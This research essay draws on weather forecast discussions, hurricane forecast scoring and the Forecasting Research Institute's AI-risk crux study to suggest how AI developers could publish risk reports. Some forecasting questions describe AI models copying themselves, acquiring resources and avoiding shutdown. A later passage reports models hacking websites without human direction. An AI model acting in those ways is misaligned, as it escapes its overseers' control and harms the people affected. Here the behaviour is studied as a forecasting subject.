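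Very little direct evidence shows that members of the public read forecast discussions and behave differently as a result. The National Research Council's *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty* (2006) confirms that the local discussions were popular online but often hard to understand, and recommends plain English, with technical detail behind a link. The council also judged that many users probably neither read nor understood the discussions that accompany monthly and seasonal climate outlooks. Web traffic can show that people opened a page, but not that they followed the argument or changed their plans.

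Even less is known about how readers use the Convective Outlook. Krocak, Ernst and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research in *The National Weather Service Storm Prediction Center's Convective Outlook* and found little evidence beyond anecdotes on whether the public uses any part of the outlook to make decisions. Researchers have mostly measured whether people can put the rating words in order, how much a phrase worries them and what they expect they would do on a hypothetical day. No study appears to compare people who read the discussion with people who saw only the rating. The tornado experiment could have made this comparison fairly cheaply by giving another group of respondents the same rating followed by two sentences of reasoning.

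Plain language may not be enough to attract readers. The Storm Prediction Center also wrote a non-technical text, the Public Weather Outlook, for days with a moderate or high risk. All nine people in the Oklahoma interviews had heard of it, but only three listed it among the products they used, and it ranked last by use. Two found it too general and one too technical. The interviewees were professionals with other sources, so members of the public might have valued it more.

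### A warning that was only in the text

*Investigating How NWS Meteorologists, Emergency Managers, and the Public Interpret Conditional Intensity*, by Ernst, Fellman and colleagues, describes the late-morning outlook for central Oklahoma on April 19, 2023. The rating was "slight" and the chance of a tornado was 5%. In the discussion, forecasters explained that storms might not form at all, but that any that did could be dangerous, which the rating and the map could not show. Their confidence that tornadoes would occur was low, they wrote, "but intensity is conditionally significant". That evening a cluster of storms produced more than a dozen tornadoes, two of which caused damage rated EF3 on a scale of 0 to 5.

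The map left out the warning because the rules let forecasters mark an area for strong tornadoes only if the chance of one was at least 10%, and here the chance of any tornado was 5%. Someone who looked only at the graphics would have seen an ordinary spring day. According to the discussion, the danger depended on whether storms formed, and readers could have watched for them on radar. Nobody seems to have studied who read the discussion that day, or whether they prepared differently.

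The center responded by moving this kind of information onto the map. Bunting (2026) announced in *Upcoming Changes to Storm Prediction Center (SPC) Day 1, 2, and 3* that from about March 2, 2026, the graphics would show three levels of intensity for how bad the weather would be if severe storms occurred. The intensity level can now change the rating too. At the second level, a 5% chance of a tornado counts as "enhanced" instead of "slight".

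Before the change, Ernst and colleagues showed an early version of the graphic to 1,409 members of the public and 444 emergency managers. Each person saw a tornado map with no intensity marking, a single marking or a double marking, and rated the risk from 1 to 5. The average rating rose from 2.96 with no marking to 3.36 with a double marking among the public, and from 2.86 to 3.66 among emergency managers. Both groups could therefore use the information once it was on a map, although emergency managers reacted more strongly.

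If forecasters repeatedly have to put the most important point in the text, the rating may need redesigning. An AI developer that often had to write "unlikely, but very serious if it happens" could publish separate ratings for likelihood and severity. The text would still be useful, because forecasters noticed the problem partly by writing down what their graphics couldn't express.

### Whether intermediaries pass the reasoning on

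A narrative with few readers could still matter if those readers use it to explain the rating to everyone else. A long AI risk report has the best chance of reaching the public this way, since journalists and officials might read it and pass on what they learn.

The weather evidence supports the first step fairly well. Forecasters in local offices rely on the center's discussions when they write warnings and briefings for their own areas. Television meteorologists use the discussions too. Krocak and colleagues report in their 2021 review that the text helps these meteorologists organise their weather story, but this finding comes from the Oklahoma study's interviews with three of them. The review also mentions broadcasters who replace the confusing category words with numbered levels on air. An intermediary should correct the rating for the audience in this way, but broadcasters don't need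 the discussion to do so.

The second step has much weaker support. Emergency managers tend to prefer graphics and often wait for a particular rating before they act. In focus groups on the new intensity map, six of the seven participants said they would share it with their partners and the public. The focus groups did not test whether they would also share the reasoning behind a rating. The hurricane messages are more discouraging. Local offices and television forecasters understand forecast discussions better than almost anyone, yet they mostly used vague words in their tweets to the public. Tweets are short, however, and a television meteorologist with three minutes of airtime may explain much more.

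Intermediaries may also read a discussion mainly to check what they already think. In the Oklahoma interviews, confirming their own view of the forecast was among the most common reasons people used the center's products. Jolley and colleagues cite two studies in which fire managers used decision tools to justify choices they had already made. A second opinion is useful if it sometimes changes the reader's mind, but these studies suggest it seldom does.

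Researchers could test the second step directly, because the discussions are public and television broadcasts can be recorded. For days like April 19, 2023, they could count how often a condition in the discussion, such as "if storms form", also appears on the evening news.

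## Hurricane discussions checked against forecast errors

A forecaster's doubts help people only if they tend to come up when the forecast is unreliable. Hurricanes are a good place to check this because the National Hurricane Center in Miami, part of the National Weather Service, publishes a written discussion with every forecast and later measures each forecast's error.

### The Tropical Cyclone Discussion

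According to the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Tropical Cyclone Text Product Descriptions*, forecasters issue a Tropical Cyclone Discussion every six hours for each storm in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. They can issue a special one at any time if a storm changes significantly. Each discussion ends with a table of the storm's expected position and intensity, the highest sustained wind speed in knots (one knot is about 1.15 miles an hour). The forecaster on duty signs the discussion with a surname.

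Some forecasters write in the first person. Azizi, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity prediction*, found "I", "my" or "me" in 813 of 12,704 discussions. They quote one from 2016 about Tropical Storm Earl, in which the forecaster preferred to keep the estimated wind "generously at 35 kt" until a reconnaissance plane could check it later that day. The forecaster gives a judgement, hints that it may be too high, and names the observation that could change it. The proposal asks AI developers to publish much the same information about their risk ratings.

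The text is especially important for hurricanes because the Center's graphics show little about how predictable a particular storm is. The best-known graphic is a cone around the storm's expected path. Eicher, Halperin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Developing Experimental Probabilistic Intensity Forecast Products for Landfalling Tropical Cyclones* that the Center sets the cone's size from its track errors over the previous five years. A storm on which the computer models agree therefore gets the same cone as one on which they differ widely. Fernandez, Barnes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predicting Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Errors using a Probabilistic Neural Network* that the probabilities in the Center's other products also come almost entirely from past errors. Eicher and colleagues write that no operational product quantifies the uncertainty in intensity forecasts, so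 forecasters have to rely on phrases such as "there is some chance".

### How the Center measures its errors

The National Hurricane Center scores its forecasts after each season. Analysts use all available data to reconstruct each storm's path and strength at six-hour intervals, and call the result the best track. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best-track position. The intensity error is the difference between the forecast and best-track wind speeds, so forecasts of 80 and 120 knots for a storm that reached 100 both have an error of 20 knots.

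The National Hurricane Center also runs a very simple statistical model that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the record of past storms. If this model has large errors too, the storm was probably hard to predict. Anyone can download the Center's individual forecast errors for 1970 to 2025 in the Atlantic and 1989 to 2025 in the eastern Pacific. The old discussions are also online, so an outsider can match each one to the error of the forecast it explained.

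The Center's procedure covers positions and winds but not the wording of the discussions, which is harder to score. A forecast of 80 knots has one meaning, but a scorer has to decide how much strengthening a sentence like "further strengthening is possible" predicts, and how large an error would justify the doubt it expresses. A single accurate forecast doesn't show that the doubt was unwarranted, since an uncertain forecast sometimes turns out exactly right by luck.

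### What Schumacher and colleagues found

Schumacher, Vila and Vincente (2015), in *Evaluating Subjective Uncertainty Information in National Hurricane Center Tropical Cyclone Discussions*, ran a pilot study using content analysis, a method of counting predefined features across many texts. They recorded how often forecasters wrote about uncertainty, what type of statement they made and what evidence they cited, including agreement or disagreement among computer models and the large-scale weather around the storm. They then compared the statements with the actual forecast errors. They hoped the results would also give developers of new numerical tools a standard to beat.

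*An Examination of Situation-Specific Uncertainty Statements in Tropical Cyclone Forecast Products* (Schumacher and Dagg, 2016) examined two years of Atlantic discussions for statements of confidence and uncertainty. Most of the forecasts with the largest errors, for both track and intensity, had no uncertainty statement in the discussion. The study then checked these cases for warning signs forecasters might have used, such as wide disagreement among the models.

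Both studies were conference presentations, and no fuller publication seems to have followed. The abstracts contain no counts and no criteria for what qualified as an uncertainty statement. The 2016 finding, that most of the worst forecasts had no uncertainty statement, is hard to interpret without knowing how common such statements were in general. Suppose forecasters expressed uncertainty in 20% of all discussions. The finding would be true if 8 of the 20 worst forecasts came with such a statement, and doubts would then have been twice as common before a bad miss as they usually were. It would also be true if only 2 of the 20 did, but doubts would then have been half as common as usual, and readers would have done better to ignore them.

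Either way, a coastal resident who relied on the discussion to warn of large forecast errors would have had no warning before most of them.

### A simple way to score confidence

A basic version of the comparison needs only a spreadsheet. A scorer reads each discussion without knowing how the forecast turned out, tags it "uncertain" or "confident", and compares the average errors of the two groups. The ten 24-hour intensity forecasts below are invented.

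| Tag | Errors (knots) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Confident | 0, 5, 5, 5, 10, 35 | 10 | 5 |

The median error is much lower for confident forecasts than for uncertain ones, so the forecasters' words are informative. But the largest error, in a forecast that could have killed people, is in the confident group. It raises that group's mean error from 5 knots to 10, so a scorer who reported only the means would conclude that the tags barely matter. Reporting only the medians would hide that error.

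The method also exposes a forecaster who hedges everything, because there would be no confident forecasts to compare with the hedged ones. This is useful for AI risk reports, where a long list of caveats can look like candour.

Many discussions contain no statement about confidence. A real study would need to group these separately, because Schumacher and Dagg's finding is about missing statements, not misplaced confidence. It would also need separate tags for track and intensity, since a forecaster can be sure of one and unsure of the other.

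The scorer also has to compare similar storms. *Understanding Forecast Uncertainty*, a set of National Hurricane Center training slides, puts the growth in track error at 40 to 45 miles a day for weak tropical storms but only 25 to 30 for hurricanes. A forecaster who expressed doubt about the path of every weak storm would therefore score well without any insight into a particular one. Finally, successive forecasts of the same storm tend to repeat the same mistake, so ten bad forecasts of one hurricane are much weaker evidence than ten bad forecasts of ten hurricanes. Azizi and colleagues allow for this by treating each storm as one unit when they calculate margins of error.

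### Hurricane Otis

On the evening of October 22, 2023, Otis was a weak tropical storm off southern Mexico with winds of 35 knots. The biggest change the forecaster reported in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Otis Discussion Number 3* (2023) was a northwestward shift in the predicted track. Just over two days later, Otis hit Acapulco as a Category 5 hurricane, the highest category, with winds of 140 knots. Reinhart and Reinhart (2024) report at least 52 deaths and $12–16 billion in damage in *Hurricane Otis*, the Center's post-storm report.

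By 4 a.m. on Tuesday the winds had risen to 55 knots, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Otis Discussion Number 8* (2023). Six hours later, in the center's *Tropical Storm Otis Discussion Number 9* (2023), the forecaster Pasch wrote that "steady strengthening seems likely" until landfall and set the forecast above most of the computer models. Pasch also noted a higher than normal chance of rapid intensification, usually defined as a gain of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, and said the forecast might go up again later that day. An Air Force plane was due to measure the storm that afternoon.

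In *Hurricane Otis Special Discussion Number 11*, issued that evening less than seven hours before landfall, Blake (2023) estimated the winds at 125 knots, saw "no signs of this explosive intensification stopping" and predicted that Otis would reach Category 5. The table compares the two forecasts with the best track. Times are in US Central Daylight Time.

| Forecast issued | Forecast for | Forecast wind (knots) | Best-track wind (knots) | Error (knots) |
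|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10 a.m. (No. 9) | Tuesday 7 p.m. | 70 | 130 | 60 too low |
| Tuesday 10 a.m. (No. 9) | Wednesday 7 a.m. | 80 | 85 | 5 too low |
| Tuesday 7 p.m. (No. 11) | Wednesday 1 a.m. | 140 | 145 | 5 too low |
| Tuesday 7 p.m. (No. 11) | Wednesday 1 p.m. | 90 | 40 | 50 too high |

The forecast for Wednesday at 7 a.m. was very accurate only by coincidence. Pasch expected an 80-knot hurricane that was still at sea. By then Otis had peaked at 145 knots, crossed the coast and lost much of its strength over the mountains. Numerical forecasts are easier to score than sentences, but they can score well even when the forecaster was wrong about how the storm would develop.

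One scorer might tag Discussion 9 "uncertain" because it mentions rapid intensification and a possible increase in the forecast, while another might tag it "confident" because it says "steady strengthening seems likely". Otis counts as a success for the forecaster if the tag is "uncertain", and as one of the worst failures in the archive if it is "confident".

Pasch got the direction of the error right and mentioned the flight that would reveal it. But a reader told of a possible "upward adjustment" to a forecast peak of 80 knots might expect 90 or 100, and nothing in the discussion would have prepared them for 145. In Axios' *How Hurricane Otis shocked forecasters in a "nightmare scenario"* (2023), Mike Brennan, the Center's director, said "we were expecting a hurricane", but added that a Category 4 or 5 hurricane has very different impacts.

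The caveat was also easy to miss. The discussion ends with three key messages. The first is only that Otis will become a hurricane before it reaches the coast, and none mentions rapid intensification. Anyone who skipped the technical paragraphs, as the new format of the local discussions encourages people to do, would have seen no hint that the forecast might be far too low.

### What the post-storm report adds

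Reinhart and Reinhart found that the Center's 24-hour intensity forecasts for Otis were off by 29.5 knots on average, compared with 8.9 knots for eastern Pacific storms in the previous five years. At 48 hours, the average errors were 51.7 and 12.8 knots. The computer models had larger errors than the Center at almost every forecast period, so following them more closely would not have helped.

Early on, the models made Otis much too weak. Some predicted that it would dissipate because of dry air and an increase in wind shear, a change of wind with height that can pull a storm apart. The shear turned out weaker than predicted. Otis was also small and far from most instruments, which made its current strength hard to judge. On Tuesday at 1 p.m., estimates from satellite images ranged from 60 to 90 knots, while measurements from the plane indicated about 100. By the time forecasters received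 the plane's data, the rapid intensification was well under way.

Discussion 9 seems to have been wrong about the storm's current winds as well as the forecast. Pasch put the winds at 60 knots at 10 a.m. and cited satellite estimates of 55 to 65. The best track has 65 knots three hours earlier and 100 knots three hours later, so the winds at 10 a.m. were probably already above 65 knots. Pasch had expected the plane to provide a better estimate, but had no reason to think the satellite estimates were so far off.

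Statistics based on other storms would not have covered the gap either. Azizi and colleagues built a model that attaches a range to each 24-hour intensity forecast, designed to contain the true value 90% of the time. The range contained the true value about 92% of the time across all their test storms but only 70% of the time for Otis, whose largest jumps in intensity fell outside it.

The report's critique of the forecasts covers the storm's formation, track and intensity, and the official watches and warnings, but not the wording of the discussions. To find out whether the forecasters' stated doubts were the right ones, readers have to compare the discussions with the report on their own.

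### A risk named in advance, and a false alarm

A forecaster did better with Ian in September 2022. Azizi and colleagues describe Discussion 10, written when Ian was a tropical storm with 40-knot winds. The forecaster cited statistical guidance that supported rapid intensification. Ian gained 30 knots in the next 24 hours and 60 knots in 48. Readers therefore knew about the main danger while the storm was still weak.

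However, the wording was fairly similar to the wording before Otis. Both forecasters mentioned signs of rapid intensification, but Otis gained 90 knots in less than a day. Numerical forecasts could distinguish the two cases better. Eicher and colleagues tested an experimental graphic that includes the "strongest reasonable" intensity at landfall, which the storm should have a 10% chance of exceeding. A scorer could check this over many storms by seeing whether about one in ten exceeded it.

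Forecasters' doubts can also be wrong. A week before Ian, a forecaster wrote that Tropical Storm Madeline might briefly intensify, though cooler water and stronger shear lay ahead. The storm instead lost 15 knots in 24 hours. A study that selected cases for having the largest forecast errors would leave out false alarms like this one. Azizi and colleagues chose Ian and Madeline as illustrations after seeing the results, so the two storms can't show how often forecasters' doubts are right.

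### Reading the whole archive

Azizi and colleagues also tested whether the discussions contain useful information. They trained neural networks to predict how much a storm's winds would change in 24 hours. One version used 13 measurements of the storm and its surroundings, and another used the discussion as well. On storms from 2022 and 2023, adding the discussion reduced the average error from 9.89 to 8.90 knots.

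Part of this gain may come from the forecasters' own predictions and the timing of the discussions. Azizi and colleagues removed the forecast table from each discussion, but forecasters often repeat their forecast in the text, which they usually publish three hours after the time of the measurements. The Center's own forecast was still more accurate than the network's, with an average error of 7.69 knots against 8.97 on the same cases. The experiment shows that the text helps to predict the storm, but it doesn't test whether forecasters express doubt at the right times.

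But the study suggests an easy way to find out. Azizi and colleagues had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, sort 40 discussions by whether the forecaster gave a personal opinion, weighed evidence or mostly reported facts. The models agreed on 34. All six disagreements were over how much reasoning a text needed to count as more than factual. Researchers could use the same approach to tag thousands of discussions as expressing confidence, uncertainty or neither, then match the tags to the Center's error database. They would want people to check a sample, since two models from the same company may make the same mistakes. This would supply the counts missing from Schumacher and Dagg's work.

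### What a developer could copy

Forecasters can write only about the uncertainty they notice. Requiring Pasch to list more caveats might have produced another sentence about rapid intensification, but probably not a warning that the satellite estimates were far too low. Likewise, an AI company that doesn't suspect a flaw in its monitoring can't name that flaw as a crux, however honest it is.

A published archive at least lets other people find such gaps later. AI risk reports come out too rarely to build one quickly, but a company could partly compensate by including twenty or thirty small predictions in each report, with its confidence in each. It might predict how the next model will score on a hacking test, or how many unreported incidents a search of old logs will turn up. Outsiders could then check whether the company's confident predictions were right more often than its uncertain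 ones.

The company also has to keep the old issues online as it first published them. A developer can correct its own past ratings, but only for the errors it has found. The Center still has Discussion 9 on its website, including the forecast of 70 knots.

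## An experiment in finding the cruxes of disagreement about AI risk

Hurricane forecasters learn within days whether the doubts they expressed were justified, but people who disagree about AI catastrophe may never find out. It would therefore help them to identify earlier events that would change their minds. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make and use forecasts, paid 22 people to look for such events. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues wrote in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that they knew of no earlier project that had measured how informative forecasting questions about AI were.

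The Institute had run a larger tournament in 2022. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who are generalists with outstanding records on short-range questions. Months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. Critics attributed this to limited engagement and weak advocates for the worried side, so the Institute tried again with fewer people and much more time.

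### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried researchers

The Institute chose participants who disagreed about AI risk. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the Institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. This selection left out most people with views in between, who may be more typical readers of a risk report.

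The participants argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The Institute turned the best into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

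The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Part of this small convergence came from the news. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were responding more to AI.

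Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. In a survey at the end, each side could state the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. Written reasons helped these people understand their opponents but didn't bring their views much closer, and readers of a well-argued risk report might react the same way.

### How to measure a crux

Call the outcome U, here a catastrophe by 2100, and the possible crux C. A forecaster estimates the chance of U, the chance of C, and the chance of U if C happens. The chance of U if C doesn't happen then follows, because today's estimate has to be the weighted average of the two later ones:

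P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

The simplest measure of a crux is how far the forecaster expects to move:

Expected shift = P(C) × |P(U given C) − P(U)| + P(not C) × |P(U given not C) − P(U)|

The vertical bars make both rises and falls count as positive. Without them the sum would always be zero, because a forecaster who expects to become more worried should be more worried already. One sceptic realised this during the project. The sceptic had said there was perhaps a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, and immediately raised the forecast tenfold.

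For two forecasters, the gap is the difference between their estimates of U:

Expected narrowing = gap now − [P(C) × gap if C + P(not C) × gap if not C]

The two usually also disagree about P(C), so the Institute uses a value between their estimates (the geometric mean of their odds). If the result is negative, learning the answer would probably widen their disagreement.

The table applies this to two participants, identified by the aliases the Institute gave them. The crux is whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild.

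| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding | 31.5% | 15% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| Risk if METR finds this | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it doesn't | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

Yael expects to move by about 4.8 percentage points and Blake by less than 0.01. Their combined chance of a positive finding is about 22%, so the expected gap afterwards is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. Knowing the answer would narrow their disagreement by roughly one point.

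Rosenberg and colleagues give a slightly larger figure, 5.35% of the disagreement or 1.2 points, because they use logarithms. They consider a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Their "value of information" replaces the simple differences in the expected shift with this measure of the distance between a new estimate q and an old one p:

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

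They then compare the result with the value of a crystal ball that would reveal U itself. Even a promising crux scores low on this scale. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 20%, and would move to 28% if an event with a 35% chance happened and to 15.7% if it didn't. Learning whether the event happens would provide about 2% of the crystal ball's value.

### An important question that moved nobody

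One question was whether the US government would require developers to test AI systems before deployment by 2030. The median concerned participant gave this an 80% chance and the median sceptic 10%, the largest gap on any question in the study. It looks like an excellent crux because people constantly argue about such rules, the answer will be public, and the two groups expected different answers.

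But the answer made no difference to their estimates of catastrophe. The concerned median was 21% with the rule and 21% without it, and the sceptics' median was 0.1% either way. For a pair with those estimates, the expected shifts are:

- **Concerned:** 0.8 × |21 − 21| + 0.2 × |21 − 21| = 0
- **Sceptic:** 0.1 × |0.1 − 0.1| + 0.9 × |0.1 − 0.1| = 0

The gap is 20.9 points before and after. At least half of the forecasters in each group would not have changed their estimate.

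The participants spent only ten minutes on this question, so their reasons are not well developed. One plausible explanation is that a testing rule might reduce the risk, but governments might adopt it only because AI had become alarming, and the two effects could roughly cancel out.

Five other questions also had no value for the median person in either group. One was whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030. Another was whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI models adopting sub-goals that help with almost any aim, such as acquiring resources. One concerned participant said such demonstrations would be too easy to produce. The METR question is about a similar danger and did far better, so a developer could choose the right subject for a crux but still set an uninformative threshold.

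### What the best cruxes explained

The METR question was the best of those due by 2030 at bringing the two sides together. Counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions, it ranked first for 49 of the 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. But most of the expected agreement comes from METR finding nothing, which would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to about 23%. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1%, but that sceptic saw only a 1% chance of such a finding.

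Other questions would probably have widened the gap. The worst was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, would halve their estimates of catastrophe by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%. Most sceptics who answered would not change their estimates, because they didn't trust those researchers' reasoning. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. An AI company that cites its own safety team's confidence may similarly fail to persuade outside readers.

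When the Institute picked the most informative question for each person separately, the median question had about 5% of the crystal ball's value for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics. Several cruxes together might explain more, but Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask about combinations, and the separate figures can't be added because the events are related. Each group had 11 people, so much of the ranking below the top few questions could be due to chance.

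Low estimates also limit how likely cruxes can be. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of news that would raise it to 1%. So a developer that honestly rates a risk "very low" must also think any event that would greatly raise the rating is unlikely. Naming improbable cruxes isn't by itself evidence of bad faith. To judge them, readers need to know how likely the developer thinks each event is and how far the rating would move if it happened.

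For a safety decision, an unlikely event that would greatly change a forecaster's risk estimate may matter more than the crux with the highest expected value. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags. One red flag for the sceptics was AI autonomously swinging a democratic election. They thought this very unlikely, but it would have raised their median risk estimate about tenfold. A useful list for developers would include both red flags and the cruxes with the highest expected value.

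### Generating better questions with conditional trees

Participants in a debate may fail to think of the best questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic way to find these questions. They interviewed 21 experts, most of them concerned about AI risk, and three superforecasters for about an hour each.

An interview might go like this, with invented numbers. An expert puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 10%. The interviewer asks for an event that has at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030 and would change that estimate a lot. The expert suggests that large companies will let AI systems do much of their purchasing without human involvement, which would raise the estimate to 15%. The interviewer asks the expert to suppose that this has happened and to name another event by 2050, and then a third by 2070. The result is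 a chain of warning signs, with a new estimate of the risk at each step.

The Institute's staff turned the experts' suggestions into 75 questions with precise conditions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the risk of extinction. For comparison, they did the same for ten of the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting platforms.

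Nine of the 13 tree questions in the comparison were more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions due by 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative, a difference that would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time if the two sets were equally informative. For questions with later dates, the difference was similar in size but not statistically significant.

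The platform questions were a weak comparison, since users hadn't chosen them for what they reveal about extinction. Even the best tree question provided only about 6% of the crystal ball's value, against 0.3% for the best platform question. It combined two conditions, large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response. Developers could also combine conditions, for example by asking about a serious incident that their monitoring missed.

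The eight judges were relatively sceptical about AI risk and sometimes spent a minute or less on a forecast. McCaslin and colleagues found the method very laborious and recommend writing only one or two questions per interview. A company could do this by interviewing a few of its own staff and some outside critics before each report.

### What has happened to the forecasts since

Most of the 2030 questions, including the one about METR, have four years left, but one has effectively been resolved. Participants had forecast whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving at least one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, which includes the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of that hypothesis, produced with AI, appeared in November 2026. The median sceptic had given AI a 20% chance of solving one of the problems, and the median concerned participant 10%.

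By both groups' own forecasts, AI solving such a problem should hardly change their view of the risk of catastrophe. That makes it a poor crux, even though it would be a historic result in mathematics. The concerned group's median was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't. The sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%.

In the 2022 tournament, the experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress in mathematics. The experts were closer, but this doesn't show whose estimate of catastrophe is better.

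Another question, which sceptics found fairly informative, was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after the system sought power. The power-seeking may already have happened, because the question's rules count hacking without human direction, and Anthropic's models hacked real websites in 2026. But the answer is "yes" only if the developer responded by trying to disable or destroy the system. A developer's cruxes need similarly exact conditions, or people will argue about whether the cruxes have occurred.

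It is harder to test whether people change their minds as they predicted, and the early signs are not encouraging. Concerned participants generally expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but three of them lowered their estimates during the project because governments and the public had started to take AI more seriously.

Forecasts also changed when participants spent longer on a question. One question was about two AI disasters in close succession, the second much larger than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, concerned participants gave a median 37% risk of catastrophe if this happened. When they took about an hour, the median fell to 17%, below their starting estimate. Individual answers in the longer exercise ranged from 6% to 90%. If a risk team adds a crux to its report at the last minute, an hour's thought may show that it isn't one.

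Outsiders can check some of this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* contains the participants' forecasts, under aliases, and the code for the analysis. In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series on a forecasting platform, anyone can forecast the risk of near-extinction, four of the most informative warning signs, and how each sign would change the risk. A survey that returns to the same people and publishes their reasons, such as the Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, could check more by asking panel members, after an event like the Riemann proof, whether their forecasts had changed as predicted, and by comparing their new reasons with the old ones.

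### Disagreements that next year's evidence won't settle

The two groups agreed about more than their headline estimates suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

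The Institute also asked when AI might cause extinction, the loss of half the human population, or very low human well-being. The table shows the median answers, which don't add up to exactly 100%.

| When one of these first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

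The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years are fairly close. Much of their disagreement is about timing, and two people could expect all the same things in 2027 but have very different views about 2060.

The two groups also reasoned differently. Sceptics tended to think that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, so they multiplied several probabilities and got a small risk of extinction. Concerned participants often thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, so multiplying those probabilities lowered their estimate of survival. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted demonstrations. A single test result can't show which approach is better.

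*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the arguments into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Observations in the coming year could settle some of the factual premises but are unlikely to settle the moral ones. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests another way to locate a disagreement: take someone else's breakdown of the problem and fill in your own probabilities. If developers published the steps behind a rating, with a probability for each, critics could substitute their own and see which step accounts for most of the difference.

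Developers' ratings usually cover current models or the next few months, so some of the long-run disagreement doesn't affect them. But some of it does, because a company rating the risk from its current models still has to judge how likely training is to produce dangerous goals and how much weight to give an untested argument.

A single probability can hide this kind of ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one known face and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six, counting only the known star, and four in six, counting every face that could have one. A developer could likewise publish a lower figure for the risk its evidence supports and a higher one for the risk its evidence can't rule out.

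It could also state how much of the rating depends on its near-term cruxes. Suppose a company puts a risk at 1% and names three cruxes for the coming year. It could add that it would still put the risk at 0.8% if all three turned out well, because most of its concern is about how models might behave in situations that no current test can reproduce. Readers would then know that a good year wouldn't mean the risk had nearly disappeared.

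## Central bank minutes and the effect of publication on debate

Published cruxes and probabilities help readers only if the company's staff argued over them before settling on a rating. But people may argue differently once they expect outsiders to read what they said. The best evidence comes from central banks, which publish both their decisions and the reasons for them. In 1993 an accident at the US Federal Reserve let economists compare the same committee's debates when its members expected outsiders to read them and when they didn't.

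### The transcripts that staff had kept

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Its 19 members are the seven Federal Reserve governors in Washington and the 12 regional Reserve Bank presidents, and 12 of the 19 vote at any one meeting. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write minutes. Before recording over the tapes, they typed up a nearly word-for-word transcript and filed a copy. Members believed that no record except the minutes survived.

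Most members learned this on a conference call on October 15, 1993. Henry Gonzalez, who chaired the House Banking Committee, had been pressing the Fed to open up, and the Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability* mentions a series of apparent leaks to the press. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, told Congress that the committee could not work well if members feared publication of their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions". The Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts after five years, and in February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings. The wait can be longer in practice, as with the 2010 transcripts, which came out in January 2016.

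The transcripts up to October 1993 therefore record people who thought they were speaking in private, while later speakers knew that the public would eventually read every word. The committee already published its votes and a short summary of each meeting that did not name speakers, so the change added only the debate to the public record.

### Fewer objections to the chairman

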